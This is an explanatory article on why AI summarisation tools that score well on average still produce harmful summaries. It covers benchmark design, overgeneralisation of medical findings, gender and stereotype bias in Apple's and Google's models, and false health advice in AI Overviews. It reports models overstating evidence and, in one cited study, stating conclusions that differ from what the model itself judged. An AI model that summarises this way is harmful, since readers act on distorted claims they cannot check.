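# Harmful outputs from AI summarisation tools that are accurate on average: causes, detection, frequency and mitigation

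## What makes a summary harmful, and what does an average score leave out?

An AI summarisation tool produces a short text from a longer source, which may be a text, a recording or a set of web pages. Phones condense several notifications into one line. Google shows a generated summary, the AI Overview, above its search results. Chat assistants condense press articles to answer questions about the news, and meeting software turns an hour of discussion into a page of decisions. In clinics, an AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. People use these tools to avoid going through the source, so an error in the summary usually reaches someone who has nothing to compare it with.

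Nearly all current tools rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The tool combines the source and an instruction, such as "summarise in three sentences", into a prompt. If the source is speech, a speech-recognition program transcribes it first; if the source is the web, a search step picks the pages. The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software selects one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the summary is complete. Many older summarisation programs copied whole sentences from the source. A language model composes new ones, so its summaries read smoothly but can contain things that the source does not. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentences with the source, although some makers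 add a check afterwards.

### Kinds of error, and how much they matter

Suppose that a clinic sends a patient this (invented) letter:

> Stop taking ibuprofen. Take one 5 mg amlodipine tablet every morning. Ring us if your ankles swell. Friday's blood test may show whether your kidneys have recovered.

Each summary below contains one kind of fault.

| Fault | Faulty summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
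| Unsupported claim | Stop ibuprofen. Take one 5 mg amlodipine tablet every morning for two weeks. | The letter gives no end date. |
| Omission | Take one 5 mg amlodipine tablet every morning and ring the clinic if your ankles swell. | The instruction to stop ibuprofen is missing. |
| Distortion | Stop ibuprofen and take amlodipine every morning. Friday's blood test will show that your kidneys have recovered. | An open question has turned into good news. |

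An unsupported claim, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission here means only missing information that was in the source and that the reader needed. A distortion changes the meaning of a point from the source, often by dropping a negation or a qualifier such as "may". These categories overlap, and some annotators would call the sentence about the kidneys an unsupported claim.

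Severity is how much harm an error could do if a reader acted on it, and errors of the same kind can differ in severity. If the first summary had added "with a glass of water" instead of "for two weeks", the letter would have supported the addition just as little, but hardly anyone would have been harmed. A patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug after two weeks might be. The summary with the omission may be the worst in the table, even though every statement in it is accurate, because the patient could keep taking a drug that the doctor wanted to stop. A summary is harmful if it has at least one error severe enough to mislead a reader in a way that harms someone. The person harmed may not be the reader. For example, a news summary that misquotes a politician harms the politician.

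The definition of severity is based on what an error could do, because actual harm is hard to observe and people disagree about what counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that distinguishes incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns* covers a BBC test of AI assistants on news, published in February 2025. The monitor labels the entry as a whole an incident, with reputational, psychological and public-interest harm, but its labels for individual press reports of the test vary. It labels the BBC's own article a hazard on the ground that nobody had reported direct harm, but a Yahoo article with the identical headline an incident on the ground that misinformation is itself a harm.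 Grading errors by what they could do avoids this dispute, since a grader can judge the letter summaries above without knowing whether any patient followed them.

### Faithfulness and truth

All of these errors concern how a summary relates to its source, which researchers call faithfulness or grounding. This is separate from whether the summary is true. If the clinic typed 5 mg when the doctor had prescribed 10 mg, a summary that repeats the 5 mg is faithful but wrong. A summary can also add a true statement that the letter doesn't support, such as that amlodipine lowers blood pressure.

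Models that are good at staying faithful to a document are not always good at getting facts right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four tests from Google. On FACTS Grounding, which asks for responses that stay within a given document, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%. On another test, which asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory, the older model scored 63.2% and the newer one 76.4%. A buyer who wants a tool for summarising contracts could therefore choose wrongly by looking at a general accuracy score. A search summary needs to be both faithful to its sources and factually correct, because the tool chooses those sources and a faithful summary of a bad web page still misleads the reader.

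### What the leaderboards count

Two well-known public leaderboards score models on faithfulness. Vectara, a company that sells software for generating answers from retrieved documents, has run one since 2023. It rebuilt the leaderboard in late 2025 because the leading models had bunched together at the top. The new test set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and ranges from ordinary news to technical reference manuals, with some texts as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara asks each model to summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of a model's summaries that score below 0.5.

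When Vectara relaunched its leaderboard, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, which Vectara credits with top-of-the-line reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Rates were much higher than on the old leaderboard, as Vectara had expected, because it had picked longer and harder articles. A model's rate depends on the texts used to test it.

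Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024. Cheng and colleagues describe the second version, which keeps the original prompts but replaces the judges. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and a request for a summary, an answer or a rewrite. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the document and request support every informative claim in the response. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, after a further deduction for responses that do not properly address the request. In the December 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The margins of error are about plus or minus two points, so the order from second to fourth place means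 little. Both sets of standings predate every model released in 2026, so they are more useful for showing how the boards work than for choosing a model now.

The two leaderboards treat unhelpful responses differently. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, so a model that declined to summarise difficult articles would lower its hallucination rate, and the refusals would show up only in the answer rate. FACTS Grounding counts an evasive response as inaccurate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and drawbacks of wind energy from a research report and gets one sentence saying that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report supports everything in that sentence, but the response is useless to the user, and Vectara's published rules contain no penalty for it.

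With such different rules, the same model can look excellent or poor. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents another Vectara leaderboard, FaithJudge, which uses a language model as judge and puts annotated examples in its prompt. GPT-4.1 has a hallucination rate of 11.94% on FaithJudge and a failure rate of 54.4% on FACTS Grounding. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates are 6.26% and 30.1%. The two benchmarks use different tasks as well as different judges, so these results don't contradict each other, but quoting either one as a model's "accuracy" is not very informative.

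The judges also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara, reports that both purpose-built detectors and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. The FACTS team compared its judges with human raters on 320 responses and reported precision and recall, from which the counts here are reconstructed. The human raters failed 68 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of those and wrongly failed 42 that the humans had passed. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. Errors in the two directions partly cancel in the average, so the overall score can be close to the human one even when many individual verdicts are wrong. This is tolerable for ranking models, but it makes a judge's verdict a poor basis for saying that a given summary is safe.

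Even with perfect judges, an average score would leave out three things that matter to someone deploying a tool. First, it would not count most omissions. The second letter summary, which omits the ibuprofen instruction, contains no unsupported statement, so a perfect faithfulness detector would pass it on Vectara's leaderboard. On FACTS Grounding, it would fail only if the judges decided that it did not address the request. Second, the average depends on the benchmark's mix of inputs, which may differ from the user's. Vectara's set is split almost evenly between simple and complex articles, and Vectara finds higher error rates on complex articles and, in general, on longer ones. A model that erred on 2% of the simple articles and 10% of the complex ones would have an error rate of about 6% there, but an engineering firm that used it only for manuals would see a rate closer to 10%. Third,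 neither benchmark grades severity, so "with a glass of water" and "for two weeks" would lower a model's score by the same amount.

### From sentences to summaries

Some studies report errors per sentence or per claim, and the leaderboards above report them per summary or response. The two units give very different numbers for the same tool. Let *p* be the chance that a sentence contains an error and *n* the number of sentences. If errors occur independently, a summary has no error at all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the share of summaries with at least one error is

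1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A vendor could truthfully advertise a summarisation tool as 99% accurate if 1% of its sentences contained an error. But if errors were independent, about 18% of its 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). The share would be about 5% for five-sentence summaries and about 39% for 50-sentence summaries, the length of a detailed meeting record.

A rate per summary can also be converted to a rate per sentence. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on Vectara's board was 13.6%. If we assume its summaries had ten sentences each, the rate per sentence would be about 1.5%.

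The assumption that errors are independent is often false. A model that misreads who is speaking in a transcript will probably get several sentences wrong in the same summary. This clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer summaries. With 1% of sentences wrong and 20 sentences per summary, the share of faulty summaries could be as low as 1%, if every sentence in each faulty summary were wrong, or as high as 20%, if no summary had more than one error. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the upper end. A hospital therefore has to check whole notes to find out how many contain an error, because it can't work that out from a per-sentence rate alone.

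### Why the more accurate tool can do more harm

Suppose two tools each write 100,000 summaries, and each faulty summary contains one error. Tool A makes errors in 2% of its summaries, and 1% of those errors are severe. Tool B makes errors in only 0.5%, but half of its errors are severe.

- Tool A produces 2,000 faulty summaries, of which 20 are severe.
- Tool B produces 500 faulty summaries, of which 250 are severe.

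B scores higher than A on a leaderboard, 99.5% against 98%, but produces more than twelve times as many severe errors in use. The important measure is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are severe, and the usual score reflects only the error rate. For B to do no worse than A at its present error rate, no more than about 4% of its errors could be severe. The example is invented and B's severe share is deliberately extreme, but ordinary errors can produce a gap of this kind. For example, a tool could be very good at avoiding clumsy additions and still occasionally drop a "not".

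Real figures on severity are harder to find. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied the short hotel highlights that a language model writes for the comparison site trivago. Crowd workers marked suspect passages in 496 pairs of description and highlight, classing each as absent from the description, taken out of context or contradicting it. They marked no errors in 58% of the highlights. The researchers then graded a sample of 60 marked passages by their likely effect on the business. They found no actual error in 32, low impact in 13 (clients would probably not complain), medium impact in 13 (clients might complain without asking for money) and high impact in 2.

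Two of the 28 genuine errors were severe, about 7%, but with so few cases the true share could easily be several times smaller or larger. Contradictions of the description tended to have the highest impact, followed by claims that nobody could check against it. The researchers graded impact by the likely harm to the company. "High" means that a client would probably demand compensation or that the company's reputation would be at serious risk. That scale is reasonable for a booking site, but one for clinical notes would have to start from injury to the patient, who may never learn that the note was wrong and so never complain.

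## Why do tools that score well still mislead?

Many researchers think that language models have largely solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) traces that view to three recurring findings: people tend to prefer the models' summaries to human ones, language-model judges do too, and the models' summaries contain fewer hallucinations. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* also found that the 300-word summaries GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 wrote of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation were not significantly different from the experts' work.

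These findings mostly concern how well a summary reads and whether it adds anything. A rater who prefers the smoother of two summaries may not notice that it lacks a warning. Most of the errors such tests miss come from ordinary steps in summarising.

### Deciding what to keep

A one-page summary of a three-hour meeting leaves out most of what was said, so the model has to choose what the reader needs, usually without knowing anything about the reader. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), a language model summarised decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from the standpoint of a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and other legal actors. The legally relevant facts in the summaries differed systematically with the role, and the summaries for adversarial roles were more selective than those for neutral ones. Most users of summarisation tools assign no role, but the summaries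 they get are still selective, and they can't tell whose purposes the selection would suit.

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) shows how much AI summaries can leave out. The reporter Hilke Schellmann and a team of academics and journalists gave four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in three American communities. Three prompts asked for summaries of about 200 words and three for about 500, and the team ran each prompt five times. Every chatbot except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the people who had summarised the same meetings, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones, and more hallucinations than their short summaries.

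ChatGPT-4o did best, with fewer than 1% of its facts invented or wrong. That would score very well on a faithfulness leaderboard, but on long summaries all four tools fell short of the human benchmark, which was a set of summaries that took three to four hours each. This is likely because 200 words hold only the main decisions, which everyone would pick, while 500 words leave room for less important facts, which people would choose differently. Some of the missing half may therefore be facts that another careful person would also have left out. The article gives no counts of facts.

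The selection can also depend on details that should make no difference. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' assessments of the needs of 617 older people in a London local authority. Rickman used a language model to swap the person's gender in a copy of each text, and kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and words. Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019 for comparison. Since the inputs differed only in gender, any systematic difference in the summaries had to come from the model.

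Llama 3 showed no such difference. Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems when the person was a man, and 8% more for mental health problems. It wrote "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and "complex" 167 times compared with 105. Some individual pairs of summaries differed more. One man's summary said he had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman called these "subsequent health complications". Gemma described another man, aged 84, as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described a woman with the same record as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations".

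Rickman also searched all the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the records. He found 18 cases among about 1.6 million opportunities to invent a medical term, so the differences came mainly from omission and vague wording. A hallucination detector would have passed nearly all of these summaries, because a sentence about "health complications" is true of someone with delirium. The average differences are modest, and because the software picks words partly at random, some contrasts between individual pairs will be due to chance. Rickman did not test whether care workers would act differently on the two versions. He worries that because councils allocate care by need, a person who looks less needy on paper may get less of it. Both 2024 models were small, and Llama 3 did not show the problem, which suggests that a buyer can test for it and choose a model without it.

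### Losing the limits of a claim

One medical abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as dulaglutide being "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim that the drug is safe.

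The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the largest study of this kind of distortion. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025.

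Two experts labelled the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalised, and a third person who did not know where the texts came from agreed closely with them on a sample of 100. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of the following:

- made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic);
- put a result in the present tense, so that "was effective" in one trial became "is effective";
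- recommended an action.

Generics are risky because readers can take them to cover some, most or all members of a category. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that generics invite overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences read them differently.

Generalised conclusions already appeared in 54% of all the abstracts and 20% of the medical ones, so Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the number of abstracts with such a conclusion from the number of summaries with one. The table gives the result for the 100 medical abstracts, in percentage points. They tried a plain request for a summary, a prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a prompt that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

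| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Those by the other six models did, and the newer models were often worse than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, led with "up to 73 per cent", the figure for the worst model with the worst prompt. That result is still remarkable, because LLaMA 3.3 generalised 73 of the 80 medical abstracts with a restricted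 conclusion after being explicitly told to avoid inaccuracies.

Overall, that instruction backfired. Across the models that received it, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times those for the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. They tried only one wording, which did not mention scope or tense, so other requests for care might still work. Lowering the temperature setting had a larger effect in the other direction. At temperature 0, which makes the choice of words as predictable as possible, the odds were 76% lower than at the more usual 0.7.

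For the comparison with people, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the 100 full articles, which medical experts had already summarised in the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained generalised conclusions were 4.85 times those for an expert's. The paper and the press release both describe this as nearly five times as likely, which overstates the difference unless such conclusions are rare. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained them, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% for the models, a little under three times the experts' rate. The experts also write for other doctors, and the models might have compared less badly with university press officers.

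Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two reasons why models overgeneralise. The first is that scientists often overgeneralise too, in the texts used to train the models. The second is fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters favour confident and widely applicable answers, training will push the model towards them.

In a blog post, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study counts any broadening beyond the original wording as an error. He argues that researchers routinely go further than their abstracts in their own discussion sections, and that people expect a summary to do some interpreting. He has a point about severity, since some of the broader claims would harm few people. In one of the study's examples, a trial found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and the summary said it "does not significantly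 increase" them. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, because a doctor might prescribe the drug based on it. The study's rates therefore measure a type of distortion, only an unknown part of which is harmful. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that they did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, but someone who has only the summary can't judge that either.

### Do newer models still do it?

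The newest models in the study date from early 2025, several generations ago, and a search found no repeat of the study on 2026 models. Grawitch ran the three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, but he tested only one article and calls the test anecdotal.

The closest evidence on current models concerns longer reports that draw on many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write cited reports. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another searched for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. A language-model judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant a material gap. About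 a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, as did roughly half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and between 85% and 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research, depending on the test set. A human annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may well be lower, but they are unlikely to be small.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that the weakness may lie in how models report what they can work out. He tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly only 8% of the time and made the questions sound partly studied. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also showed a larger gap between what they judged and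 what they reported. The task differs from summarising a single text, but the result gives reason not to expect better models alone to fix overstatement.

Negations cause related problems. "No evidence that the drug works" can mean that nobody has tested the drug properly, unlike "evidence that the drug does not work". *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes confused the two. In another case, it stated that no randomised trials of an operation existed but still answered that the operation helped. AI scribes have a similar problem with speech, and a later section covers notes that recorded retracted treatments as given.

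### Guessing and merging

Sources are often ambiguous, and a short summary leaves little room to explain the ambiguity. For example, a phone might condense the invented message "Anna told Maria that her biopsy was clear" to "Maria's biopsy is clear". If the biopsy was Anna's, the summary wrongly reports a clear result for Maria. The model produces a probable sentence even when the source is ambiguous, so its guesses tend to follow whatever was common in its training text. The next section describes an audit that looked for stereotypes in how Apple's notification summaries resolve such ambiguities.

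A tool can also attach a fact to the wrong person or source. The risk is highest when it draws on several documents about people with similar names. The mistaken-identity case from Aachen, discussed under monitoring, is an example of this kind of error.

Summaries can merge findings from different sources, just as they can merge details about different people. Singha Roy and colleagues give the example of a report on three techniques for making large models cheaper to run. The sources showed that each technique can cut costs in particular settings. The report claimed that using all three "ensures" that very large models can run without becoming much slower, but none of the sources tested them together. A checker that looks up each technique in its own source would find support for every part and pass the sentence.

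### Faithful summaries of poor sources

A faithful summary reproduces any faults in its source. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, a model that repeated a generalised conclusion from an abstract was scored as accurate, whether or not the evidence justified that conclusion.

Tools that search the web can also mislead because they may see very little of the pages they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues checked two of the systems they studied and found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, GPT-5.6 Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet usually gives the headline result, so the model misses the caveats further down the page.

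The researchers then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. This is consistent with the idea that part of the overstatement comes from the text the models were given. It also shows that a more specific instruction than "do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not always backfire.

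Giving a tool full documents does not help if the documents are wrong. Singha Roy and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others (2026) in which a single misleading document could lead research tools to false conclusions in their final reports.

### Where the failures concentrate

These errors are more common on some inputs than on others. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when the question asked which of two approaches was better, because such a question presupposes that one is. In the CJR test, the tools had trouble with long summaries.

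Rickman, in *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, measured how subject matter affects what summaries leave out. He had six small models from 2024 and 2025 summarise criminal-justice texts, such as sentencing remarks and offending histories, and checked which risk-relevant facts the summaries kept. They kept 93% of these facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. With a different method of matching facts, the terrorism figure was 74%.

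| Model | Facts kept, shoplifting | Facts kept, terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.6% | 71.8% |

Rickman does not explain the gap. More intricate case histories could cause it, as could safety training that makes models avoid details of terrorism. The results are self-published and he may still revise them, but the gap is in the same direction for all six models.

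A good average can hide differences like these. Suppose 97% of a tool's inputs are easy and it fails on 0.5% of them, while the other 3% are hard and it fails on 20% of them. In 100,000 summaries, the easy inputs produce 485 failures and the hard ones 600. The overall failure rate is about 1.1%, but 55% of the failures come from the 3% of inputs that are hard. A benchmark without hard inputs would show a failure rate of 0.5%.

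Developers can also have an incentive to work on the easy inputs instead of the hard ones. Halving the failure rate on the easy inputs would cut the overall rate to about 0.8%, which would be a visible improvement on a leaderboard, but all 600 failures on the hard inputs would remain.

A tool that is more accurate on average can even have more of its failures concentrated in one type of case. Suppose a police force used one of Rickman's models on a mix of 97% shoplifting and 3% terrorism cases, with the same number of facts in each case. GPT-4o mini would lose about 8% of all facts, with only a tenth of those losses in terrorism cases. Grok 3 mini would lose about 0.3%, but roughly 70% of those losses would be in terrorism cases, where a missing detail could do the most harm.

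## How often do summaries shown to the public go wrong?

Apple and Google show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them. Outsiders can't randomly sample these summaries, because notifications are private and only Google knows what its users search for. The published figures therefore come either from errors that users happened to notice or from inputs that researchers chose.

### Apple's notification summaries

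In December 2024, in the week that Apple launched its Apple Intelligence AI features in the UK, an iPhone notification under the name of BBC News read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The notification summarised three BBC stories, and BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* notes that it was accurate about the other two, on Syria and South Korea.

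On 21 November, a notification condensing three New York Times stories read "Netanyahu arrested", according to a screenshot that the BBC could not independently verify. The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Pixel Envy's blog post *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* adds an example from its author's phone, on which a story about an anti-vaccine lawyer became "vaccine lawyer helps pick health officials". In both cases the model changed the meaning of the story by dropping one short element, "warrant" or "anti-". A notification has room for only a few words per story, so small omissions can seriously mislead readers.

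These cases don't show how common such errors were. Users could report bad summaries from their phones, but Apple had not said how many reports it received and declined to comment to the BBC.

Apple had tested the feature before releasing it. Apple (2024) describes an evaluation with 750 responses each for emails, messages and notifications. Human graders marked each summary on five dimensions and classed it as poor if any one mark was poor. Overall, Apple's model wrote better summaries than a comparable model. It also "did not amplify sensitive content" in over 99% of the inputs Apple had designed to make it do so.

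The 99% figure comes from a test for sensitive material, not accuracy, so a summary that turned an arrest warrant into an arrest could pass. Apple also acknowledged that its summaries sometimes lose important nuance, which describes the Netanyahu and vaccine errors well, but it did not say how often this happens.

A sample of 750 is also small for detecting rare errors. If one notification summary in 1,000 contained a serious error, Apple would have had a 47% chance of finding none in its sample (0.999⁷⁵⁰), yet someone who received 30 summaries a day would see about one such error a month.

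### The audit of Apple's model

Apple switched off summaries for news apps in response to the false headlines. It still summarises personal and professional messages, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* notes. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, audits the model that writes these summaries. The model runs on the device and has about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). AI Forensics reached it through the framework that Apple offers to outside developers for use in their own apps, so the auditors could write their own inputs and repeat them as often as they liked.

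| What the auditors tested | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary mention a person's ethnicity? | 200 invented news stories, each in four versions | Yes for 53% of White, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian protagonists |
| Does it keep a person's first name? | 200 real BBC headlines | Yes for 80% of women and 69% of men |
| Does it decide whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to? | About 70,000 scenarios with two people in different professions | Yes in 77% of cases; 67% of these choices followed gender stereotypes |
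| Does it invent other associations? | 900 ambiguous social scenarios | Yes in 15% of cases; 72% of these followed stereotypes |

The 900 social scenarios come closest to the harmful errors described earlier. In one, the text says that one of two clients has tested positive but not which one. The model attributed the positive test to the client described as gay. In others, it linked a Syrian student to terrorism and called a pregnant job applicant unfit for work, although the source supported neither claim. A model that had to choose between two people and did so at random would match a stereotype about half the time, so 67% and 72% indicate a real bias towards stereotypes.

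The auditors gave the same scenarios to Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a third as many parameters. It invented an association in only 6% of them, compared with 15% for Apple's model. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, so the high rate for Apple's model was not simply the result of using a small model. According to The Decoder, 59% of Gemma's inventions followed stereotypes. This figure is a weaker basis for comparing the models, because 6% of 900 is only 54 cases. If the auditors summarised each scenario once, its margin of error is about 13 points in either direction.

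Accounts of the audit give different sample sizes. The Decoder and AppleInsider both report that AI Forensics analysed more than 10,000 summaries, but the pronoun test alone had about 70,000 scenarios. The ethnicity test produced another 8,000 summaries, because the auditors ran each of the 800 story versions ten times. Adding the 900 social scenarios and the 200 headlines brings the total to roughly 79,000, so "more than 10,000" is true but far too low as a total. The press figure may leave out the pronoun test, since the other tests add up to 10,900 summaries if the auditors also ran each headline ten times, but this is a guess. The discrepancy doesn't affect the percentages, because each test has its own denominator. The 15%, for example, is a share of the 900 social scenarios.

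AppleInsider stresses that the auditors made their inputs ambiguous on purpose. The 15% rate therefore applies to ambiguous texts, and nobody has published how many real messages are ambiguous in this way. If one in 100 were, the model would invent an association in about 1.5 of every 1,000 messages. The notification summaries people receive could also differ from the audit's. Apple fine-tunes an adapter, a small add-on to the model, for its own email, message and notification summaries, and developers may get the model without it.

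### Google's health advice

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health information in AI Overviews, after charities, health groups and professionals had raised concerns. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* summarises two of its cases. In one, Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts told the newspaper was the opposite of the correct advice and could leave patients too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. In the other, a search for the normal ranges of liver blood tests returned many numbers without accounting for the patient's sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that AI Overviews also gave false information about cancer screening for women, and that health professionals warned such errors could lead people to ignore symptoms or delay treatment.

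The liver case is a good example of a harmful omission, because the numbers could all be correct for somebody and still reassure a person whose own result is abnormal.

An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), also records the experts' warning that the errors could increase mortality. The investigation shows how severe errors in AI Overviews can be, but not how often they occur, because reporters looking for bad answers don't count the good ones.

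### Nine correct answers in ten

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often Google's AI overviews are accurate. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times article on the results. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Oumi then used its own checking model, HallOumi, to test whether the pages linked from each overview supported the answer. The last row of the table was calculated by multiplying the published figures.

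| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Google's answers became more accurate, but the share that a reader could confirm from the links fell by about a quarter. This is possible because a model can answer correctly from its training and then link to a page that doesn't contain the answer.

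Some of the wrong answers came with links to the right page. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Other wrong answers came with links to poor sources. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, and linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

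The article also describes errors from outside the test. A Canadian data analyst who had seen a headline about the late wrestler Hulk Hogan asked Google when he had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a joke blog post in which he won an invented hot-dog-eating contest for journalists. A day later, a Google overview that was faithful to the post named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating.

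A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" and argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions do not resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so the set is harder than a random set of factual questions. It also notes that HallOumi can make mistakes and that nobody checked whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

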